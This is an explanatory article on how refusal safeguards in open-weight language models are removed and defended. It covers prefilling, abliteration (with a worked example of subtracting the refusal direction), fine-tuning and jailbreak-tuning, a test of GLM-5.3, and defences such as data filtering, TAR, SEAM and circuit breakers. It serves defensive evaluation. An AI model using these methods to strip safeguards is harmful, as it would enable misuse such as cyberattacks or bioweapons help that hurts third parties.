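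A judge's mistakes add up over 115 tries, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without a prefill and scored those answers the same way. In this baseline, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests, so prefilling could add at most 17 percentage points. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next had the highest refusal rates without a prefill.

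Prefilling bypassed the refusals of nearly all the models. The best single strategy succeeded for 74% of requests on Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and for over 90% on Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss-120b. When an attacker could try all 23 strategies, the success rate was close to 100% for almost every model. Larger models generally resisted the attacks no better than smaller ones from the same family, and in one Qwen3 family they did worse.

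The success rate depended heavily on the wording of the opening. Across six recent models, a general promise to help succeeded for 19.6% of requests on average, a promise that named the subject for 47.1%, and the best strategy for 73.7%. A developer who tries only "Sure, I can help" will underestimate the model's vulnerability. The requests mostly asked for general information and needed little reasoning, so the study doesn't show how well prefilling works for technically difficult requests.

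### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it gives a final answer. An attacker can prefill either part, meaning write its opening words for the model to continue. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning, most of the models that complied produced the harmful material in the reasoning, then often refused in the final answer. They counted these cases as successful attacks because the material was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions. An evaluator who reads only the final answers would miss this material, but an attacker running a private copy can read all of the output.

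Two models resisted the general strategies better than the rest, but did much worse when the researchers adapted the attack to them.

| Model | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Any of the 23 strategies, applied to the reasoning | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Any of the 23 strategies, with the reasoning skipped | At least 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | One prefill written for this model | 92.2% |
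| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Best single general strategy | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Any of the 23 strategies | 75% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | One prefill written for this model | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | The same prefill, with the reasoning cut short | 83.8% |

The researchers wrote the special prefill for gpt-oss-120b after looking at how it responded to borderline requests outside the test set, and they refined it little. A developer who knows the model better could presumably do the same in an afternoon. If the test uses only general prefills, the 25% and 32.4% reflect the choice of prefills more than the model's resistance to attack.

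Skipping the reasoning makes the model worse at solving problems. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b normally solves 96.2%, and skipping the reasoning lowered this by 10 to 54 percentage points under nearly all the strategies. The prefill written for gpt-oss-120b lowered it by only 4.8 points and also produced longer harmful answers, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754 for the general strategies. The lost reasoning would matter to an attacker who needs the model to solve a problem, but may not matter to one who wants facts.

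### Removing the refusal direction

The attacker has to supply a prefill for every answer, whereas abliteration changes the model once. The method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a refusal direction in each. Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the poses could be dangerous.

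Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers and the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A request that the model would refuse produces the hidden state h = (4, 2). Its component along r is the dot product, 4 · 0.6 + 2 · 0.8 = 4. Removing the direction means subtracting that component:

h − (h · r) r = (4, 2) − 4 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

The new vector has a dot product of zero with r, so later layers receive no component in the refusal direction. A harmless request with the hidden state (2, −1) has a component of only 0.4 along r, so removing it changes the state slightly, to (1.76, −1.32). The hidden states of real models contain thousands of numbers, so removing one direction leaves nearly everything else in place.

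An attacker can do the subtraction while the model runs, or edit the weights so that no layer writes anything along r. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but editing the weights produces an ordinary model file that anyone can copy and use. The edit needs no gradients and no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5.

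The paper also examined a single adversarial suffix, on the smallest Qwen model. The suffix reduced the component of the model's activations along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless instructions. Abliteration thus seems to make permanent an effect that the suffix had on one request at a time.

Arditi and colleagues tested edited models on 159 HarmBench requests, with and without the system prompt. The system prompt contains standing instructions that a developer or company places before the user's text.

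| Edited model | Success with the default system prompt | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

An evaluator who kept the default system prompt would have concluded that abliteration hardly works on Llama-2 70B. The owner of a private copy can delete that prompt, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for this attacker. The safety guidelines in Llama's prompt don't seem to explain the whole difference. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the two model families also respond differently to system prompts in general.

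The edit did little damage to other abilities. After the edit, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school mathematics problems, down from 91.2%. Most of the other models also stayed within the margin of error. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test on common misconceptions, where the largest model in each of the five families lost 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions deal with conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so the edit may have changed how the models approach those questions.

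Later research has found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they differed, although safety refusals were more like one another than like refusals of unclear requests. Several components of refusal remained after ablation. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarises work from 2025 that found that whole families of directions could control refusal, and that models still registered a request as harmful after a jailbreak suppressed the refusal.

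The later research doesn't make abliteration much less of a threat. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used the same subtraction on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Struppek and colleagues tested abliterated versions of recent models on their 179 requests, with five runs per request. The attack succeeded for 78.2% on Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% on the Instruct version and 98.3% on gpt-oss-120b. The later research does mean that a developer who removes one direction and still sees refusals should try others before calling the model robust.

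### Undoing refusals with a little training

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights by following the gradient, as the original training did, but on examples in which the model complies. It works so quickly partly because the loss pushes hardest on correct tokens that the model considers unlikely. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is *p* − 1. Suppose an attacker trains the geese model on a request for a poem, with the poem as the answer. If the model gives the first word, "Sure", a probability of 0.02, the slope is −0.98. For a later word with a probability of 0.9, the slope is −0.1. Training therefore pushes almost ten times as hard on "Sure", the word that begins the agreement, as on the later word. The model already learned to write poems in pretraining, so fine-tuning doesn't need to teach it that.

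If refusals on many subjects depend on closely related directions, a few examples can weaken them all. Arditi and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning leaves many of a model's internal mechanisms intact. In one case, researchers reversed a model's training against toxic language by rescaling a few weights.

Ordinary training can have the same effect by accident. A company that adapts a model to answer questions about its products will mostly train it on helpful answers, which don't reward it for keeping its refusals. The company should repeat its refusal tests on the adapted model, even if every training example was harmless.

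*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, measured how far such changes go by testing 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families against nine kinds of tampering. Six used harmful training examples, two used harmless ones to imitate accidents, and one altered the embeddings while the model ran. The software tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, or 360 trials per model, because a single fixed setting might have worked poorly on a particular model and made it look safe.

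Hossain and colleagues scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which gives each answer between 0 and 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Among the settings that cost the model no more than a tenth of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they chose the one with the highest average StrongREJECT score. These averages are not success rates, since an average of 0.85 could come from answers that were all fairly helpful or from a mixture of excellent answers and refusals.

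Every model reached at least 0.74 under the strongest attack against it. Without added defences, the models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The strongest attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training examples with a jailbreak prompt. It averaged 0.84 across the models, compared with 0.82 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power, so an attacker gains little by using it. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B with published defences built in, and attacks broke those too.

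Hossain and colleagues also compared finished models with their base versions, which had no refusal training to remove. After the worst attack, Qwen3-4B scored 0.85 and its base version 0.89, so the developer's safety work still made a small difference. The finished Llama 3 models, however, scored slightly higher than their base versions after tampering. Their refusal rates were similar, so the difference apparently came from the finished models writing better answers.

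The University of Waterloo's press release on this work, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, describes the 21 models as among the most popular open ones. They were also small, with at most eight billion parameters, and several were base models that few people would use as chatbots. In a limited test of two larger models, LoRA training on a few dozen harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to a score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their smaller versions. Size gave no protection here either, although the largest open models are many times bigger than these two.

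### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

In September 2026, Anthropic tried several of these methods on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, one of the most capable open models. The concern was cyberattacks, at which the model is unusually capable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple methods got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Vonk's blog post about the test, *Open weights, no brakes* (2026), gives the results for each method, with 50 runs per variant.

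| Route | What the attacker changes | GLM-5.3 complied | Cost | Through Claude's API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story | The request, which presents the task as a security exercise | 64% | Running the model | Possible, but Claude refused |
| Prefilling | The start of the model's reasoning | 92% | Running the model | Impossible; the API does not allow it |
| Abliteration | The weights | 100% | About $4,400 | Impossible; customers cannot get the weights |

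Vonk gives a price only for abliteration. The other two routes need no computing beyond running the model, but GLM-5.3 is too big for a laptop, so it needs rented data-centre hardware. With 50 runs, chance alone could shift the 64% by about 13 points either way, and the difference between 92% and 100% is too small to rank those two routes with confidence.

The $4,400 paid for about 2,200 hours of GPU time. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200, so most of the money presumably went on trial and error. $1,200 is still far more than the $5 that Arditi and colleagues reported for a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024, but a determined individual could afford it. Many attackers will not have to pay it, since other people put modified copies of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release.

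The model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests before the edit and between 2% and 12% afterwards. These figures are consistent with the 100% in the table because they come from a broader set of requests than the simulated attacks.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it benefits commercially from the conclusion that a rival's open model is unsafe. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". But Z.ai had announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also said it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. A refusal rate above 90% suggests that these safeguards had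 some effect, though they failed against an attacker who controlled the model.

The result is easy to believe because groups that don't sell models have found the same weaknesses in Z.ai's earlier models. FAR.AI's prefills had already worked on GLM-4.7. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, described the safeguards and security of GLM-5.2, the immediate predecessor of GLM-5.3, as mixed.

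Fasano and colleagues report that the attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. But the API rules out prefilling and abliteration, so those attacks don't test Claude's training. Only the cover story was tested on both models, and Claude had the protection of Anthropic's whole service during that test. The comparison with Claude is therefore fair for someone choosing which model to attack, but it doesn't show that Claude's refusals would withstand abliteration if its weights leaked.

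The prefilling attacks by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which worked on Claude in 2024, support this reading. Anthropic's API no longer allows any customer to prefill responses.

### When the altered model complies but can do less

All these tests can exaggerate the danger if they measure only compliance. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on how much ability the model could lose and chose the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. Most questions in that test have ten options, so guessing would get about 10%. The model answered almost anything, but its answers would have been of little use. With the limit in place, the score could not fall below about 53%.

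Suppose a model can do 60% of a set of difficult tasks but refuses 95% of harmful requests, so an attacker gets useful help about 3% of the time. One altered copy never refuses but can do only 20% of the tasks, so it gives useful help 20% of the time. A second copy refuses 20% of requests but can do 58% of the tasks, so it gives useful help about 46% of the time. An evaluator who ranks the copies by compliance would pick the first and report a risk of 20%, less than half the real figure. Reporting the first copy's 100% compliance rate as the risk would more than double the real figure.

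Attackers can try different fine-tuning settings, as Hossain and colleagues did, and usually find some that make the model comply without ruining its abilities. An evaluator whose first attempt ruins the model may therefore wrongly conclude that attackers have to choose between compliance and ability.

Two methods with similar compliance rates can give answers of different quality. Struppek and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare answers from prefilled and abliterated models for clarity, completeness and depth. The prefilled answers were rated better in 86.9% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but the abliterated ones were rated better in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The comparison used the best answer to each request, chosen from up to 115 for the prefilled models and five for the abliterated ones. This favours prefilling, so the Qwen result is more convincing.

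The choice of ability test matters too. Vonk reports that abliteration caused no drop in GLM-5.3's score on science questions, but that score is weak evidence that the edited model can still carry out a long cyberattack. In the TamperBench experiments, when MMLU-Pro scores fell by a tenth or more, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases. A general test therefore catches most of the damage but can miss some. StrongREJECT can't be relied on to catch the rest, because it rates how specific and convincing an answer is, and a damaged model can give specific, convincing answers that are factually wrong.

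A better check uses tasks that need the same skills as the harmful ones but that the original model doesn't refuse. For a model with strong cyber skills, these could be finding and fixing bugs in the evaluator's own test programs. The evaluator gives the original and every altered copy the same tasks, tools and number of tries, and reports their scores next to the compliance rates.

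## Choosing protections that stay in the weights

When someone runs a private copy of a model, only the protections in its weights still apply. During pretraining, a developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Later, the developer can train the model to hide such knowledge, to keep refusing harmful requests after someone edits the model, or to break down if someone trains it further. Keeping knowledge out has worked better so far than these later methods, but it suits only some kinds of harm.

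### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used ordinary web and scientific text for some models, and the same kind of text with dangerous biology removed for others. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects that are close to bioweapons research but fairly harmless in themselves.

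The filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from biology papers. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking, so they stay in the training data after very little computing. A small classifier then scores the rest, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold. The most thorough version added 0.83% to the computing needed for training.

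O'Brien and colleagues concentrate on two variants. The strong filter skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more of the terms, which removes 8.4% of documents in the main part of training. The weak filter does the same at first but uses the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens. The word list alone caught 98% of the relevant documents, but in a check that included web pages, 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else.

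| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, model sees all four answers | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 25% |
| WMDP-Bio, test scores each answer separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 25% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% | 25% |

For the first row, the researchers left out questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. On the full test, always picking the longest option scores 46%. Some guessable questions probably remain, which may be why the filtered models beat chance in the first row but barely do in the second.

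O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with protections added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not change their scores.

This is a large improvement on earlier protections but still a small obstacle. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, roughly 0.2% of the GPU time needed to train the model. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Anthropic paid in its test of GLM-5.3, an attack would cost about $70. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little, and they expect good training data to be the bottleneck. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum includes test questions, which an attacker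 doesn't need, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public database.

An attacker can also supply the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the right abstract, as did the unfiltered model, so a search tool or a textbook could make up for some of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the facts without the model. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices, and the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test on large models. The questions were also meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so the result shows that a filtered model can find an answer in a text, which is much easier than planning an experiment from it.

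The provider of a closed model could turn this weakness into an advantage by giving a database of the missing facts only to customers it trusts, but the developer of an open model can't control who supplies those facts to the model.

### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data of gpt-oss, reusing GPT-4o's filter for hazardous text and cutting several biology datasets by about half (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After training both models to stop refusing, they found similar scores on biology tests and concluded that the cut had no substantial effect.

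The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Suppose 40 documents in the training data mention a certain fact. Halving the data leaves about 20, which may be enough for a large model to learn the fact, whereas a filter that catches 98% leaves about one. The comparison also involves two different models, so other differences between them could have hidden a small effect. It measures the effect of the halving, not of the separate filter for hazardous text. Casper and colleagues take the result as a sign that how well filtering works depends on how a developer does it. They complain that developers rarely publish how much data they removed, which makes such comparisons difficult.

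A developer who wants filtering to count as a protection should therefore publish the share of relevant documents the filter caught and, ideally, compare smaller models trained with and without the filter.

### Which harms filtering can reduce

Filtering works best when the harm requires precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing a whole field of science or engineering can give durable protection, but removing a niche topic within a field does not. Presumably the model can work out much of a niche topic from what it knows about the rest of the field.

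Filtering also fails against general tendencies, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests, since a model can, for example, insult someone without knowing any rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could also bring the unwanted behaviour back. Two groups had found earlier that such models were sometimes worse than unfiltered ones at resisting harmful prompts, perhaps because a model has to recognise harmful text to reject it.

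Hacking is harder to filter out because much of the knowledge needed to attack a program is also needed to repair it. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate the two. Until someone shows that it can, the developer of a model like GLM-5.3, whose main danger is its skill at cyberattacks, can't count on filtering to remove that skill without also removing skills that defenders want.

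Developers of models for biological sequences already rely on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data of Evo 2 leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, and ESM3-open leaves out many viral proteins. Other researchers improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody knows how much effect the filter had before the fine-tuning.

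### Finer filters and training against a subject

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole article on farm geese, even if only one sentence deals with a dangerous infection. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, label individual tokens instead. In training, the model either receives the unwanted tokens without learning to predict them or receives a placeholder instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, a closely related subject.

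In the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens in the training data left the model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents left it equivalent to an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and lost a little ability in biology. It was also easier to train to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused almost as many ordinary questions as medical ones.

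*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further and uses some of the removed documents in training, taking one step that increases the loss on medical text after every 50 ordinary steps. Glarou and Jaggi then count how many PubMed tokens an attacker must train on to bring the model's loss on such text down to that of an unfiltered model.

| Model with 1 billion parameters | Tokens the attacker needs | Increase in loss on biology questions |
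|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 1.01 |
| Document filtering and training against medicine | 2.09 million | 0.59 |

Training against the subject made the attack about 20 times as long as document filtering alone did, compared with three times as long for the smallest model in the study. This trend is encouraging for larger models, although Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for the largest one. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the model trained on, and every protected model eventually reached the unfiltered level.

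These numbers look much worse than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably mainly because the studies measured different things. Predicting medical text gets easier once a model picks up the style and vocabulary of medical papers, whereas WMDP-Bio questions require particular facts. The attacker in *DETER* also trained directly on PubMed, while the unfiltered model used for comparison had learned from web pages. Developers should measure both text loss and multiple-choice accuracy, because text loss can make a protection look weaker than it is, and a multiple-choice test can miss knowledge that the attacker has recovered.

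### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Filtering requires a new training run, so developers who already have a finished model would rather remove the knowledge from it. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a common method, fine-tunes the model until text on the unwanted subject produces hidden states close to a random vector, while keeping the hidden states for other text near their original values.

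After unlearning, the model stops answering, but most of what it learned may still be in the weights. Suppose a model stores 1,000 facts about geese and can use them only through one shared connection. Unlearning may cut that connection and leave the facts in place. If someone then trains the model on ten of the facts, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to restore the connection, which also brings back the other 990. A model that never learned about geese would gain only those ten.

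Real models are more complicated than this, but the experiments are consistent with it. Glarou and Jaggi found that the loss on medical text fell steeply at the start of an attack on an RMU model, but gradually in a model they had trained against the subject from the beginning. On Rathi and Radford's largest model, undoing RMU took about two-thirds as many tokens as undoing document filtering, and one-thirteenth as many as undoing token replacement.

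O'Brien and colleagues suppressed biology knowledge in an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the hidden states for harmful text. When they then fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text, the suppressed knowledge quickly returned. That text can hardly have taught the model those facts, so they must still have been in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, similarly describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact.

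An evaluator can check for this by fine-tuning the model on one half of the facts and testing it on the other half. If the second half returns too, the method only hid the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing true knowledge with false. They had a language model rewrite biology papers to include errors and mixed these versions into the training data of filtered models. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real facts, but often raised their scores on WMDP-Bio, perhaps because even false biology helped them guess what a right answer looks like.

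### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Some developers leave the knowledge in the model and try to make its refusals survive further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which makes the attack part of the training. At each step, the program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights θ to make the attacked copy safer. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write the loss as

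L_TAR(θ) = average over simulated attacks of L_safety(attack(θ))

where L_safety is low if the attacked copy prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. A second term preserves the model's other abilities by training it on harmless text and keeping its hidden states for that text close to the original ones.

Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the result of fine-tuning would take too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. Suppose a toy model refuses as long as its one weight is above 1.8. The weight is 2.0, and a simulated attack lowers it to 1.5. If the slope of the safety loss at 1.5 is −4, a training step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the original weight by 0.4, to 2.4. The same attack now ends at 1.9, and the model still refuses. An attack that runs twice as long ends at 1.4, and the protection fails. The range of attacks that the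 developer simulates therefore limits how well TAR can protect a model.

SEAM, a method from 2025, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Its loss includes the cosine between two gradients:

L_SEAM(θ) = −log L_harmful + cos(∇L_harmful, ∇L_useful) + λ · L_refusal

The first term pushes the model away from harmful answers, and pushes less as the loss on those answers grows. The second makes the gradients for harmful and useful tasks point in opposite directions. The third, weighted by λ, trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

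A model with two weights might have a gradient of (1, 2) for a harmful task and (2, 1) for a useful one. The cosine between them is 0.8. A step of −0.1 times the harmful gradient lowers the harmful loss by about 0.5 and the useful loss by about 0.4, so the model gets better at both tasks. If SEAM has turned the useful gradient to (−2, −1), the cosine is −0.8, and the same step raises the useful loss by about 0.4. In theory, an attacker who continues ends up with a model that will do the harmful task but is damaged.

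### Abliteration against TAR and SEAM

TAR and SEAM both assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of both and attacked them with prefilling and abliteration instead. They made each abliterated version by removing the refusal direction from a single layer, at one of three strengths. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so there are 96 possible versions. They counted abliteration as successful on a request if any version gave an answer that the HarmBench judge scored as harmful.

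The table shows success rates on requests from BeaverTails, a public safety benchmark. Selected versions are those that had done well on a separate set of requests.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No attack | One random version | 20 random versions | One selected version | Ten selected versions | All 96 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 13% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 85% |
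| With SEAM | 2% | 4% | 39% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| With TAR | 5% | 5% | 19% | 6% | 15% | 26% |

SEAM hardly helps, since an attacker who tests the versions beforehand and keeps the best one succeeds on 58% of requests. Against TAR, the best single version does little better than no attack, and the 26% depends on trying 96 versions of the model on every request. An attacker could do that, since the edits take little compute, but would have to pick out the useful answers. More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, so some of the rise from 6% to 26% may not be real.

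Prefilling alone succeeded for 20% of requests on the plain model, 6% with SEAM and 9% with TAR. But Kuo and colleagues used a single general opening, and other researchers have found that openings written for the subject of the request work far better.

TAR's low figures come with a large loss of general knowledge. The plain model scored 68.0% on MMLU, the version with SEAM 63.0% and the version with TAR 47.4%. Few developers would publish a model that had lost 20 points on this test. The loss may also explain part of the apparent protection, because a model that answers badly produces fewer answers that a judge will call harmful.

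Other results in the study also cast doubt on the 26%. In another experiment on the same 8B model, with a different judge and a held-out part of BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded for 99% of requests on the plain model, 98% with SEAM and 83% with TAR. On the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the rate was 76% with TAR and 93% for the plain model. For HarmBench requests, the study reports both 33% and 77% as the result of the full search against TAR, without explaining the difference. TAR does seem to make abliteration harder, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

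### What abliteration-resistant tuning gained

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to abliteration. During training, ART removes the refusal direction from each layer in turn and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It then adjusts the original weights so that harmful answers become less likely when the direction is removed from that layer, while continuing to train the unedited model on refusals.

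| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | Abliteration succeeds | After adding ART | Refuses harmless requests | After adding ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 93% | 49% | 0% | 11% |
| With SEAM | 80% | 64% | 3% | 9% |
| With TAR | 76% | 55% | 13.5% | 5% |

The drop for the plain model is substantial, but abliteration still works on half of the requests, and the model now refuses one harmless request in nine. On the 8B model, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. With ART and TAR combined, abliteration succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%, compared with 77% for fine-tuning on the plain model.

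Kuo and colleagues tested ART with the same kind of edit that it trains against. An attacker who knew about ART could remove several directions at once or use another method to find them, so these results are probably the best that ART will achieve.

### When a changed test overturns the result

Papers that propose a protection often report that it withstood thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best protections lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. A 2024 study by Qi and colleagues is usually cited to explain this difference. Casper and colleagues cite it to show that the results are sensitive to fine-tuning settings, and Kuo and colleagues cite it as evidence that simple variations of the attack defeat methods such as TAR. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because Qi's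 group and another team found that it seriously damaged models' fluency and unrelated abilities.

An attacker who fine-tunes a model can choose the learning rate, the number of steps, the examples, and whether to train all the weights or a small added set. A protection may work against the settings its designers tried but fail against others. Since the attacker needs only one combination that works, a protection's average performance across combinations is a poor measure of safety.

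Hossain and colleagues searched over such settings in TamperBench and broke all five protected models they tested. The protections were TAR, circuit breakers, an extension of circuit breakers, training with disturbed hidden states, and ReFAT. They downloaded the versions that the original researchers had published, so errors in reimplementing the methods can't explain the result. The result for ReFAT is a particularly bad sign for ART, because both simulate the removal of refusals during training in much the same way.

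*Deep Ignorance* has fared better so far, but the same team built its filter and chose the attacks, and they write that such tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. A developer who wants to rely on any of these methods should have someone else search over the attack settings and include at least one kind of attack that the protection was not trained to resist. The tests should also combine attacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering with circuit breaking withstood more than either did alone, but no combination of protections held once the attacker both fine-tuned the model and put the relevant abstract in the prompt.

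### Training against crafted inputs

Other protections deal with attackers who can't change the weights and have to work through the model's input. Adversarial training finds an attack on the current model, trains the model to refuse in spite of it, and repeats. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over harmful requests *x* of max over δ of L_refusal(θ; *x* + δ)

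where δ is whatever the attacker adds. The maximum inside the formula is itself an attack such as GCG, which is slow. Latent adversarial training saves time by disturbing the hidden states directly, because the program can adjust them continuously. O'Brien and colleagues needed only four attack steps for each training step.

R2D2 shows the limits of this approach. It was trained to resist GCG, one method of searching for adversarial inputs, but remained vulnerable to others, such as the template and random search that Andriushchenko and colleagues used.

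Circuit breakers try to avoid this by acting on what happens inside the model, whatever the input looks like. The developer trains small added sets of weights at several layers, with a loss that in simplified form is

‖h_new − h_old‖² for harmless text + max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) for harmful text

where h_old and h_new are the hidden states before and after the training. The first part leaves harmless text alone. The second turns the hidden states for harmful text until they are at right angles to the old ones. If a harmful request used to produce (4, 2), for instance, it might now produce (−1, 2), and since 4 · (−1) + 2 · 2 = 0, the later layers can no longer find the old direction.

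In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking worked well against some simple attacks. It did better than filtering when the prompt contained 16 sample questions with answers, although filtering did better on average against a version of GCG. Circuit breaking also stopped the model from using a biology abstract in the prompt, which filtering cannot do. It reduced the model's general ability about as little as filtering did.

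Circuit breakers did not withstand the adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues, which used text alone. Fine-tuning also removes the protection, even when the training text is harmless. Circuit breakers are therefore best suited to a company that runs the model itself, adds them after its own fine-tuning, and mainly wants to stop casual attempts at misuse.

### Matching the protection to the threat

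For a developer worried about private misuse of scientific knowledge, filtering data before training is the only method here with good evidence. A developer worried about hacking or fraud has no comparable option and should assume that a determined user will be able to use all of the model's capabilities. In the table, a dash means that none of these studies reports a result for that combination.

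| Protection | Crafted text from outside | Prefilling or abliteration | Fine-tuning | Facts supplied in the prompt | Cost in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
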